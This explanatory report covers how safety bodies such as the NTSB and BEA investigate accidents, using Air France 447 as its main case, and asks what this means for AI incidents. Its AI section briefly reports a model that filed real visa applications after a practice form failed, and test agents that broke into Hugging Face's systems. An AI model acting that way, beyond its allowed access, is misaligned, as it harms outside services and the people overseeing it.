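# What multidisciplinary accident investigation teaches about assessing risks from complex technology, including advanced AI

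## What a safety investigation is

A safety investigation examines an accident, or an event that could have become one, to prevent future accidents. Aviation, railways, shipping and several other industries have permanent public bodies for this work. Their investigators come from different professions, work out together what happened and why, and publish their findings with recommendations. They leave guilt and compensation to the courts. In 2026, after AI systems had caused several security incidents, lawyers, researchers and the head of one AI company proposed investigating AI failures in a similar way. It is not yet clear how much of the practice would work for AI.

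On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic at night, killing all 228 people aboard. An accident like this can lead to three kinds of inquiry. Prosecutors examine whether a person or company committed a crime. Civil courts decide who owes the families compensation and how much. Safety investigators work out what airlines, manufacturers and regulators should change.

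The BEA, the French authority for civil aviation accidents, conducted the safety investigation, and two of its investigators left for Brazil the same evening. The wreckage lay 3,900 metres down, and searchers took almost two years to find it. The BEA published its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) about three years after the crash. In it, the investigators reconstruct a sequence of a little over four minutes. The speed readings went wrong and the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain was out of the cockpit, and the two copilots did not keep control of the flight path. The aeroplane stalled, meaning that its wings no longer gave enough lift, and stayed in the stall until it hit the sea.

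The criminal case took far longer. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, according to Airbus (2026), and a trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal, convicted both companies of manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Both said they would appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Another case also took more than a decade. In September 2026 a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair over a crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people in July 2014. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) put the wait at 4,449 days.

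### Why the inquiries are separate

Airlines kept flying A330s throughout those years and needed to know what to change before there was a verdict. The BEA issued recommendations in December 2009, more than a year before searchers found the wreckage.

Courts also need stronger proof of causation than safety investigators do. To convict, a French court has to find that there was negligence and that it caused the deaths. The judges acquitted the companies in 2023 because the second was not proven. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) quotes them as seeing "imprudence" by the companies but "no indisputable link of causality". A safety investigator doesn't have to prove that link. If pilots get little practice at flying by hand at high altitude with false speed readings, this is worth fixing, whether or not more practice would have saved this crew.

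Investigators need witnesses to talk, but a mechanic who suspects that he made a mistake has good reason to keep quiet in front of a prosecutor. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, links investigators' access to crucial evidence to their independence and to the rule that they do not apportion blame. Many countries back the rule with legal protection for what witnesses tell investigators. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also does not investigate crimes. If an accident turns out to be a crime, the local police or the FBI take the lead, as the board explains in *The Investigative Process*.

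A safety report can still damage reputations. The BEA described the accident as a succession of six events, five of which concern what the crew did or failed to do. The appeal court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Danièle Lamy, who lost a son on the flight and leads the victims' association, said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because the six events describe only what happened in the cockpit, minute by minute, while the BEA addressed all 41 of its recommendations to public authorities, on subjects such as pilot training, cockpit design and the oversight of airlines. But a reader who stops at the summary will think the pilots were to blame, and a no-blame clause on the first page does little to prevent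 that.

### The basic terms

The airspeed probe can help explain the vocabulary. It is a small tube on the outside of the aeroplane, open to the oncoming air. The onboard computers use the pressure inside it to work out the aeroplane's speed.

A **hazard** is a condition that can lead to harm, in this case ice crystals in high cloud. A **failure mode** is a particular way in which a system can fail to do what people require of it. The probe can clog with ice and give a false reading, its heating can fail, or a bird can knock it off. Each of these is a separate failure mode with its own remedy.

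A **barrier** is anything meant to stop a hazard from causing harm. The probe has a heater to prevent icing. The aeroplane carries more than one probe so that the computers can compare readings, though probes of the same design in the same cloud may well ice up together. When the readings disagree, the autopilot disconnects and the pilots, who have a written procedure for this situation, must fly the aeroplane themselves. If they let it get close to a stall, an alarm sounds. Barriers include procedures and training as well as hardware, and a working barrier can still fail to help if people don't notice it or don't know what to do.

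If ice gets past the heater but the pilots follow the procedure and the readings come back within a minute, investigators would call the event an **incident**, a safety-relevant event with less serious harm or none. If instead the pilots pull the nose up, the stall alarm goes off, and they recover with height to spare, it is still an incident because nobody is hurt, but it is also a **near miss**, an incident that could have become an accident. An **accident** is an event with serious harm. Flight 447 was an accident that began with a brief fault, in which the left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds. Because the same small fault can end in any of these ways, the BEA also studied other flights on which A330s and A340s had lost their speed readings in cruise.

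A **safety recommendation** is a proposal from investigators to whoever can reduce the risk. For the probe, it might be to fit a better heater or to give pilots an hour in the simulator. Investigators usually can't compel anyone to accept a recommendation, so NTSB staff keep in touch with the recipients, track what they do and argue for the change. A recommendation doesn't have to concern the cause of the accident. Several of the BEA's dealt with flight recorders and with search and rescue, and one proposed dropping buoys to measure how debris drifts. Drift had nothing to do with the stall, but it mattered to the people who had spent two years looking for the aeroplane.

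### Annex 13 and the investigation bodies

The international rules for aviation investigations are in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency. Under clause 3.1, reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), the "sole objective" of an investigation is "the prevention of accidents and incidents", not "to apportion blame or liability". Any proceedings that apportion blame must be separate from the safety investigation, a requirement that ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) repeats. Countries write the clause into their own law, sometimes nearly word for word, as in a British order under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*.

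Annex 13 also settles who investigates. Normally the country where the aircraft came down takes charge. Flight 447 came down in international waters, so the task went to France, where the aeroplane was registered. Other countries, such as the one where the manufacturer assembled the aircraft, have a right to take part. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a country with many citizens among the victims can appoint an expert, who may visit the scene, see the factual information the lead country releases and receive the final report. In the French investigation, Brazil, the United States, Britain, Germany and Senegal had accredited representatives, and ten more countries sent observers.

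The annex applies only to aircraft. Railway and marine investigators follow other rules with much the same purpose. Countries differ in how many sectors they assign to a single investigating body.

| Body | Country | Sectors |
|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | United States | Aviation, rail, highway, marine, pipelines, commercial space |
| Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) | United Kingdom | Civil aviation |
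| Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) | United Kingdom | Railways and tramways |
| Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) | United Kingdom | Shipping |
| Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA) | France | Civil aviation |
| Transportation Safety Board (TSB) | Canada | Aviation, rail, marine, pipelines |
| Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) | Australia | Aviation, rail, marine |
| Dutch Safety Board | Netherlands | Nearly all sectors, including transport, industry, health care and defence |

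This report refers most often to the NTSB. The agency says it investigates about 1,200 aviation cases a year and roughly 60 in rail, road, shipping and pipelines combined. It manages this partly by having the companies, unions and agencies involved supply experts who work under its direction. It aims to finish each case within 12 to 24 months. Investigators gather facts at the scene and elsewhere, specialists reconstruct the sequence of events, and the team drafts a report with a formal statement of probable cause. The board's members adopt reports on major accidents at a public meeting. These phases overlap. For example, investigators may need more data from the manufacturer after analyzing an engine.

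### Why several disciplines

In a multidisciplinary investigation, people with different training work on one accident at the same time, in groups, under a single investigator-in-charge. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB announced groups for operations, aircraft structures, engines, onboard systems, air traffic control, survival factors and the helicopter. A human-performance group was to work within three of these groups to study factors such as fatigue, medication, training and workload, according to Fortune's *The NTSB will investigate the Washington D.C. plane crash. Here’s how* (2025).

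Flight 447 shows what an investigation can miss without such a mix. The BEA began with four groups, for sea searches, maintenance, operations, and systems and equipment. By mid-May 2011 the investigators had the flight data recorder's 1,300 parameters and two hours of cockpit sound. They knew what the aeroplane had done and which way the pilots had moved the controls, but they did not understand why two qualified pilots had kept pulling the nose up. After a further interim report that July, the BEA set up a fifth group, on human factors, with pilots, a specialist in cognitive science and a doctor alongside its own investigators.

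One detail from the recordings shows why they needed it. The stall alarm sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when all the recorded speeds became invalid, although the aeroplane was still deep in the stall. About half a minute later the pilot at the controls correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again, and the alarm came back. An avionics engineer can explain why an alarm behaves like this when its input data drop out. It takes a pilot to explain what the crew had learned to do at that altitude, and a psychologist to ask how somebody under great stress interprets an alarm that is silent while he does the wrong thing and returns when he does the right one. An engineer working alone might have reported that the alarm worked as designed, and a pilot that the crew ignored it. Both would have been correct, but a manufacturer could not have learned what to change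 from either report.

### The comparison with AI

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Its transcript records its inputs, written reasoning, actions and results, and is the nearest thing an AI investigator has to a flight recorder. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a mild incident. The AI company Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months, and the department processed none of them.

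A more serious incident prompted the comparison with air crashes. In July 2026 agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, according to their report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In September Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in *The Guardian* that this was not enough (the article is quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). After a plane crash, they wrote, government experts arrive with the power to compel evidence, whereas nobody had examined the OpenAI incident except "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body modelled on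 the NTSB. They granted that the breach was less severe than a plane crash, so their comparison was mainly about who investigates and with what powers.

A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach the worst accident the company had seen, according to *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026). *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (The News International, 2026) reports that in the same conversation he said some accidents are unavoidable with new technology and pointed to two US agencies as models, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NTSB. The Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules for flying, while the NTSB investigates accidents, publishes its findings and makes recommendations. The NTSB can order an airline to hand over evidence but not to change how it flies.

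## How investigation teams are put together

The NTSB usually learns of a major accident from the news media or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to Suffern and Birch's slides on the board's methods, *NTSB Investigations and the Party Process*. Staff at a 24-hour operations centre check the report and notify the organisations involved. If the accident is serious enough, they send a go-team, a group of specialists who travel to the scene to begin the investigation.

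Specialists from across the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) take turns on call, a week at a time, and have to be ready to leave within a few hours. According to the NTSB, most keep their tools, hard hats and steel-toed shoes ready but don't pack a suitcase, because the accident could be in Florida or Alaska. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 after take-off. Investigators were examining the aeroplane in Portland, Oregon, less than 22 hours later, according to *Fly By*, Featherston and Sterman's investigation of the NTSB for the American broadcaster InvestigateTV.

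An investigator-in-charge leads each National Transportation Safety Board team. One of the board's five members, all presidential nominees, travels with the team as spokesperson. Under the board's procedures in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the investigator-in-charge runs the field phase even when a board member is present, and manages the case until the board adopts a report. A career official therefore decides what to examine and whom to admit to the investigation.

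The team sets up a command post near the scene, most often in a hotel, and holds an organisational meeting. Everyone there says whom they work for and signs a roster. The investigator-in-charge names the outside organisations that will take part and assigns their experts to groups. An airline crash investigation typically has eight groups.

| Group | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Operations | The flight and the crew's duties in the days before it |
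| Structures | The wreckage and the scene, including the angle of impact |
| Engines | Engines, propellers and their accessories |
| Systems | Hydraulics, electrics, instruments and flight controls |
| Air traffic control | Radar tracks and conversations between controllers and pilots |
| Weather | Data from the National Weather Service and sometimes from local television stations |
| Human performance | Fatigue, medication, alcohol, training, workload and the design of equipment |
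| Survival factors | Impact forces, injuries, evacuation and rescue |

An NTSB specialist chairs each group. Separate teams in Washington work on the flight recorders. The groups depend on one another. The weather group, for example, works out what conditions the aeroplane met, and it needs the operations and air traffic control groups to help establish what forecasts and warnings the crew and the controllers had.

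Every evening the groups report to a progress meeting, where they may discuss only facts. If a surviving pilot has told the operations group about a warning light, the systems group can look for that light in the wreckage the next morning. Investigators also use the meeting to change the plan, ask for more people, or consider whether to issue an urgent safety recommendation.

Outside experts sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. According to the guidance attached to the form, nobody may leave the scene before signing the group's field notes. In the rare case that a member still disagrees with the notes, he or she signs anyway and writes down the specific objection.

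Work at the scene takes four to ten days, according to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*. The engine group may then go to a manufacturer to take an engine apart, and the operations group may go to the airline's training base. Each group's chairman later writes a factual report. Group members check the draft for errors, but the chairman doesn't need their agreement. Serious disputes go to a technical review meeting. The NTSB then publishes the reports in a public file called the docket. It may also hold a public hearing, sometimes before the laboratory tests are finished.

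NTSB staff analyse the facts and draft the final report without the outside experts. At the public meeting, board members can change the draft before voting on the probable cause and the recommendations. Companies and victims' families can watch but can't address the board.

The NTSB investigates other kinds of accident by the same method, with fewer groups. At a railway accident, specialists in locomotives, track and signals lead the groups. At a road crash, separate groups examine the vehicle, the road, and the company that operated the truck or bus, and investigators may add a group to map the scene. Ship accidents need a marine engineering group. The weather, human-performance and survival specialists go to every kind of accident, since drivers and ship's officers get tired much as pilots do.

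Human performance is formally part of every investigation, but in 2005 the largest American pilots' union complained that the NTSB tended to neglect it to save time or money. In a report for Congress, *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board*, Elias (2006) warned that workload and staffing could limit how far the board's few human-factors experts looked into training, policies and procedures.

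### The party system

Most people in these groups don't work for the NTSB. Under the board's "party system", the organisations involved in an accident supply technical experts, who report to the NTSB during the fact-finding.

An organisation can become a party only if its employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and it has experts the investigators need. After an airline crash, the parties usually include the airline, the makers of the aeroplane and its engines, and the unions of the pilots and flight attendants. By law the FAA takes part in every aviation case, but no one else has a right to join. Where practicable, a party must send people who were not directly involved in the accident, such as an airline pilot who had nothing to do with the flight.

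The NTSB bars lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people claiming compensation from its investigation teams. Journalists can't attend the teams' meetings, and company executives generally can't either unless a group needs their technical knowledge. Each party to the investigation appoints a coordinator who can get answers from the company without waiting for approval from above. This person should be senior, but "Not too high or financial/legal", as Suffern and Birch put it.

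Parties to an NTSB investigation may collect evidence with the investigators, check the factual reports, and submit their own proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations, which go into the docket. They may not take part in the analysis or in writing the report, and they may not comment publicly on the cause until the board adopts the report. The NTSB can remove a party that talks to the press or withholds information.

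In an NTSB investigation, an engine manufacturer's expert may help to measure a cracked fan blade and check that the factual report gives the crack's length correctly. NTSB staff decide whether the crack caused the accident, and the manufacturer can only send them a written argument. In practice, fact and analysis are harder to separate, because a group can't measure everything and needs some idea of what went wrong to decide which parts to send to the laboratory. A party with a theory to protect can influence that choice without taking part in the analysis.

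The system also lets companies act early. A manufacturer whose engineer has seen the broken part can start work on a remedy long before the final report. It may share what the engineer learned with employees who need it to fix a safety problem, as long as it tells the investigator-in-charge about any improvement before making it.

### Four hundred people

The NTSB depends on outside experts because it is small. The NTSB's *The Party System* reports about 400 employees for about 2,000 aviation events and 500 other transport events a year, or roughly six events per employee. According to the agency's newer *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it had 416 employees in September 2025 and responds to more than 1,300 new domestic events and about 450 foreign ones a year, or about four per employee. But many employees are not investigators. Featherston and Sterman counted fewer than 100 investigators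 for more than 1,200 aviation events a year, an average of more than twelve each.

The full procedure with a go-team and eight groups is therefore rare. Featherston and Sterman reviewed the NTSB's records for 2015 to 2023 and found that it initially planned to send its own staff to only about 14% of aviation events. In most of the others, nobody was badly hurt. But on average, its staff also did not go to at least 21.8% of fatal crashes each year and left the work at the scene to the FAA or others. That average includes 2020, when the pandemic raised the share to 77.3%.

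In October 2020 the lawyer Steve Barnes and his niece died when his small aeroplane crashed near Buffalo, New York. The NTSB sent nobody to the scene, although two members of Congress asked it to, and its staff first examined the recovered wreckage about six weeks later. The board concluded that the pilot had lost control "for undetermined reasons". Joe Sedor, a senior NTSB aviation official, said the agency had lost no information by staying away. This is hard to check, because the file won't include anything that the people at the scene overlooked.

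### Experts with something to lose

The parties know the most about the aeroplane, but they also have the most to lose if the investigation goes against them. The best-known example is TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people. Investigators asked whether air-conditioning units close to the central fuel tank had helped fill it with flammable vapour. Boeing, a party to the investigation, told them it had no studies on the question. It did have one, which came out only after three years, a senator's involvement and a freedom-of-information request, according to Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999). Boeing blamed a misunderstanding between its civil and military divisions.

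Norman Mineta, who had overseen the NTSB as a congressman, defended the system by arguing that the parties have opposing interests, since each wants to avoid blame and has to convince the others. He said he could not recall investigators ever catching a party withholding information. But when Salon asked Doug Herlihy, who had led operations groups for the NTSB, whether parties had ever delayed, shaded or misled, he said they did so "all the time."

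Mineta's argument holds best when all the parties see the same evidence. If a manufacturer's engineer interprets the position of a lever in a way that blames the crew, the pilots' union has someone in the room to object. But the other parties could not challenge Boeing's study, because it was in Boeing's files and they did not know about it.

Companies sometimes volunteer damaging evidence. Boeing found in its own tests that the 737's rudder could jam, told the NTSB, and redesigned the rudder at a cost of well over $100 million. Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, cited this as proof that the system worked. Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for victims' families, gave Boeing credit for honesty but said the public should not have to depend on a defendant's good faith. He wanted experts hired by the families to join the investigation.

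Hall had commissioned a study of the matter from the research institute RAND. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system works well under most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or appear to. They recommended keeping it but making the NTSB less dependent on it. As Elias describes the plan, experts from government laboratories and universities would become full members of the teams instead of only advising them. The NTSB would first survey the country's laboratories, universities and independent companies to find out what expertise each had, then sign standing agreements with them. It would also train its own staff better. Flight International reported that RAND called the agency "insular" for not already using such outside experts. Cynthia Lebow, who directed the study, opposed O'Reilly's idea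 because she expected lawyers to rush to sign up clients.

Defenders of the party system are only partly right when they say, as they usually do, that nobody else has the expertise. A university can supply a metallurgist or a specialist in fuel vapour as good as anyone at Boeing, but not someone who knows why Boeing put the air-conditioning units where it did, which alternatives it rejected, and where the records are. RAND's plan would give the NTSB independent scientists to test what a manufacturer tells it, but the NTSB would still have to ask the manufacturer about the design's history.

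Little of the plan had been carried out by 2006. Elias found that the NTSB had agreements with NASA and close links to military laboratories, but NASA and the laboratories still mostly played a supporting role. The regulations still restrict party status to organisations involved in the accident, so an independent laboratory can't be a party. Since the NTSB tightened the rules in 2017, a company that reviews its own procedures after an accident has had to tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings, and the rules list withholding information as a reason to lose party status. The duty to hand over findings covers only reviews that follow from the accident, so an older study such as Boeing's would fall under the general ban on withholding.

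The NTSB's staff has hardly grown since 2006, when the agency had 396 employees and wanted 475. Almost twenty years later it had 416, and its chair, Jennifer Homendy, was aiming for 485 to 500, according to FLYING's *No DOGE Cuts at NTSB*.

Companies can also try to influence the board itself. In November 2001 American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, crashed in New York after its tail fin broke off. Ellen Engleman Conners, a former chair of the NTSB, said that both the airline and Airbus had put intense pressure on board members over the wording of the report. She said the lobbying delayed the report but did not change the outcome. However, with two members dissenting, the board changed the order of the causal factors, giving the design of the rudder controls more weight and the airline's pilot training less weight than the staff had proposed. Elias notes that the new order better fitted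 the final report's recommendations, so the board had a reason for the change unrelated to lobbying. Outsiders can't tell whether that reason or the lobbying led to the change. Keeping the parties out of the analysis protects the staff's draft, but they can still lobby the board members who vote on it.

### Other ways to build a team

When an aeroplane crashes abroad, Annex 13 allows the countries where it was registered, operated, designed and built to each send an **accredited representative** to the investigation. This official can visit the scene, examine the wreckage, see the evidence and attend progress meetings. The NTSB fills this role for the United States and can bring technical advisers, for instance from Boeing, who work under its supervision. The manufacturer usually can't join the investigation as a party, but it can contribute its knowledge through these advisers, and a public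 official is responsible for what they do.

National officials can have loyalties too. After an EgyptAir Boeing 767 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, Egypt let the NTSB lead the investigation. The NTSB attributed the crash to how the relief first officer moved the controls, while the Egyptian investigators argued that a mechanical fault caused it. Each country's conclusion suited its own industry. That doesn't make either conclusion wrong, but accredited representatives are not neutral experts.

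Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which began work in 2005, relies mainly on permanent inspectors with backgrounds in railway engineering, operations and human factors. Because they work on one accident after another, they remember earlier cases. Railway companies must give the inspectors access and information, and can comment on a draft report, but the companies don't join the investigation as parties. The branch also trains some railway employees to record evidence that might disappear before an inspector arrives. A permanent team is easier to keep independent, but a few dozen people have to cover everything from tram brakes to signalling software, and they will still need the supplier's help with a new product.

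The Dutch Safety Board covers too many sectors to keep a full set of specialists for each, so it forms a project team for each investigation from staff with different backgrounds and consults outside experts. This suits problems that extend beyond a single industry. In 2015 the board reported on the earthquakes that gas extraction had caused in Groningen. The main question was how companies and ministries had made their decisions, and there was no wreckage to examine. The board found that until 2013 they had not taken residents' safety into account. An inspectorate for mines or for buildings would probably have studied only its own part of the problem.

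### Finland's road crash teams

Finland has used multidisciplinary teams to investigate road crashes since 1968. Each team has a police officer, a vehicle specialist, a road specialist, a physician and a behavioural scientist (Koisaari, *What can we learn from Finnish data about medical fitness to drive?*, 2021). In 2024 there were 20 teams with more than 300 members in total (European Transport Safety Council, *Finland study visit on in-depth road collision investigation 2024*, 2024). They investigate 350 to 400 accidents a year (Finnish Motor Insurers' Centre, *Investigation of road accidents*), so an average team has a new case about every three weeks.

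The team goes to the scene as soon as it can. *Good practice in collision investigation in Finland* (Parkkari, 2023) describes how the members inspect the vehicles and the road, study the injuries and any earlier illness, look into what the drivers did and why, and check official registers. They then analyse the case together and enter the data in a national database.

Every team member fills in a standard form, and all the teams use the same concepts, according to *In-depth on-the-spot road accident investigation in Finland*. The teams identify a key event, the immediate risk factors, the background risk factors, and the factors that made the injuries worse. If a driver falls asleep and drifts into oncoming traffic, for example, the drift could be the key event, falling asleep the immediate factor, an untreated sleep disorder a background factor, and an unfastened seat belt an injury factor.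 The teams record hundreds of items for each crash, and their data cover 90 to 95% of fatal road crashes in Finland. Researchers can therefore study how often illness plays a part in fatal crashes, which they couldn't learn from a single investigation.

The Finnish system also gives insurers a role that the NTSB would never allow. The institute that trains and coordinates the teams is an independent unit of the Finnish Motor Insurers' Centre, according to the centre's page *The Finnish Crash Data Institute (OTI) works to prevent road accidents in Finland*. An older article, *Case Studies of Road Accidents in Finland*, reports that an insurers' committee paid the teams' expenses. The institute doesn't intervene in the investigations, and the teams take no position on guilt or compensation. It probably helps that insurers as a group save money when there are fewer crashes, whoever was to blame.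 By contrast, an insurer at an NTSB investigation would have a large claim at stake in a single accident.

Even with standard forms, the result of an investigation can depend on who is on the team. The Federal Highway Administration's *Multidisciplinary Teams* reports that Americans on a study visit to Helsinki learned that a psychologist was only sometimes present. The examples they heard suggested that whether a team had a psychologist could change its conclusions. A few examples are weak evidence, but if the visitors were right, an apparent rise in crashes with psychological causes might mean only that more teams had a psychologist.

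### What each design buys

| Design | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB with parties | Product expertise and early repairs | Experts have a stake in the result |
| Accredited representatives | Foreign expertise through a public official | National interests |
| British rail inspectors | Independence and memory of earlier cases | Few people for many technologies |
| Dutch project teams | Can follow a problem across sectors | Less depth in any one sector |
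| Finnish road teams | Comparable data on hundreds of cases | Little room for what the forms leave out |

None of these designs is best for every accident. A fast response depends more on having experts on call than on who employs them, which is why the NTSB has a duty rotation and the British branch trains railway employees. Product expertise matters most when an accident is rare and the technology is new. Hardly anyone outside the manufacturer can explain an unfamiliar flight-control system, and the outside researchers who studied OpenAI's agents faced a similar problem. Comparable data are more useful when accidents are frequent and alike. Finland has enough fatal road crashes each year to look for patterns. A standard form for airliner crashes would yield few cases to compare and might have no field for the factor that mattered.

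The NTSB has enough aviation cases for this if it counts the small-aeroplane accidents to which it seldom sends anyone. In its *Draft Fiscal Years 2026–2030 Strategic Plan* (2026), it plans to develop standard methods for evaluating accident data in all kinds of transport by the end of fiscal year 2030. Finland began collecting comparable data in 1968, but only for road accidents.

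## Independence, legal powers and protected evidence

Even a team with the right specialists can fail if someone with a stake in the result controls its evidence, budget or report. Annex 13 therefore requires each country's investigation authority to be independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. An authority can be independent of one organisation but not another, so it helps to examine its independence from each separately.

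| Independent from | The risk otherwise | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator | It may have approved the design or missed the violation | A separate agency |
| The operator | It keeps the records and employs the witnesses | Power to compel evidence |
| The manufacturer | It knows the product best and can steer the tests | Investigators direct the tests and write the analysis |
| The prosecutor | Witnesses stop talking | Separate interviews and files |
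| The government of the day | It can delay a report or replace the people in charge | Fixed terms and a duty to publish |

Independence from the government is the hardest kind to secure, because the government pays the investigators and chooses who leads them. According to the NTSB, the Senate must confirm the president's nominees to the board, and members serve five-year terms. The law allows the president to dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and Brown sued.

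### Why the NTSB left the Department of Transportation

When Congress created the NTSB in 1967, it put the agency inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. In June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off over Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold made part of the cabin floor collapse onto the control cables, but the crew landed the plane. The NTSB recommended changing the door's lock and adding vents to relieve the pressure on the floor. The FAA didn't require the changes, and settled for an informal agreement that the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, would modify the doors. In March 1974 the same kind of door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris. The crew lost control, and all 346 people aboard died.

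Preventing a third case meant asking why the FAA had not ordered the repair. The FAA and the NTSB were both part of the Department of Transportation, so an NTSB investigator who asked this was questioning another part of his own department. Later that year Congress passed a law that separated the NTSB from the department, effective April 1975. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes the reasoning that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

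A regulator that investigates itself can reach a misleading result without falsifying anything. Its staff can study the pilots' training thoroughly and the regulator's own approval of an aircraft door only briefly, perhaps because they sincerely believe the approval was sound. Even if they investigate well, outsiders have no good way to check.

But separating the NTSB from the department would not on its own have saved the Turkish aeroplane. The NTSB had already made the right recommendation from inside the department, and the FAA was free to decline NTSB recommendations, as it still is.

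The two sides also still disagree about who should question witnesses and collect records first. In 2014 the NTSB proposed that employees of other federal agencies should contact its investigator-in-charge before doing either. The Department of Transportation objected that this could delay urgent safety orders, since its own inspectors sometimes reach the scene first. The final rule, *Investigation Procedures* (2017), returned to the wording of the statute, which gives the NTSB's investigation priority over those of other federal agencies but lets them keep their own powers.

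### What investigators can compel

Without legal powers, even an independent body will depend on the goodwill of the companies it is investigating. NTSB investigators may enter property where an accident happened or wreckage lies, and may inspect related records and facilities. The agency can also issue a subpoena, an order to testify or hand over documents, and ask a federal court to enforce it. A subpoena is less useful when a company wrongly believes, or pretends, that it doesn't have the document requested, as happened with Boeing's study of fuel-tank heating.

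The duty to preserve evidence begins before investigators arrive. After an accident, an American airline must keep the wreckage, cargo and records intact until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. People may move wreckage to rescue the injured, protect the public or prevent further damage. Anyone who knowingly removes or hides part of the aircraft faces up to ten years in prison.

In February 2023 a passenger train and a freight train collided head-on at Tempi, Greece, killing 57 people. Greece had no working independent rail investigation body to take charge of the site, and officials allegedly altered it and had material removed. In September 2026 a judicial council referred a former deputy minister, Christos Triantopoulos, and four other officials to a special court for breach of duty, according to Xinhua's *Greek former deputy minister referred to Special Court over 2023 train crash*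 (2026). Triantopoulos denies the charge. Relatives of the dead have asked ever since what fuelled the fireball after the collision, which is much harder to establish without the original soil and debris.

Investigators also need control over publication. Under international aviation rules, they should publish a final report within a year, or an interim statement on each anniversary if they need longer. *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reports industry groups' complaint that such delays limit the chance to improve safety. A report may be missing because of interference or because a small country lacks investigators or money. Outsiders can't tell which, so suspicion grows quickly. In September 2026 a campaign group, the Foundation for Aviation Safety, accused India's investigators of obfuscation over the Air India crash at Ahmedabad, according to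 *International aviation watchdog highly critical of AAIB* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

Investigators can at least demand an answer to their recommendations. The US Secretary of Transportation must reply to NTSB recommendations within 90 days. The NTSB has issued more than 15,500 recommendations and closed over 12,700 of them, and it counts 82% of the closed ones as implemented. That is about two thirds of all its recommendations, though some of the open ones may still be implemented.

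The American Trucking Associations argued that regulators would adopt more NTSB recommendations if the NTSB compared costs and benefits first, because regulators can't adopt rules that fail such a test. The NTSB replied that its recommendations are often too broad to price, that the analysis would delay urgent ones, and that the regulator would have to redo it anyway. The trucking group's argument is reasonable for expensive proposals. Still, a good reason not to give investigators the power to make rules is that, after the next accident, they would have to judge whether their own rules had contributed to it. Congress tried to remove that conflict of interest in 1975.

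### Evidence planned in advance

Much of the best evidence exists only because somebody decided years earlier to record it. An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores at least 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls. It also carries a cockpit voice recorder, which captures speech, alarms and other sounds. Manufacturers test the memory units against an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. Investigators could still read the recorders from Flight 447 after searchers brought them up from the seabed.

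Regulators also have to decide how long a recorder's beacon should transmit and how many hours of sound the recorder should keep. The locator beacons on Flight 447's recorders were designed to transmit for 30 days, which was too short for a search in deep water, and the BEA recommended 90. The voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines 737 that lost a panel in January 2024 kept only the last two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the sounds of the accident. Later that year Congress ordered airlines to install 25-hour voice recorders, including on existing aeroplanes by 2030.

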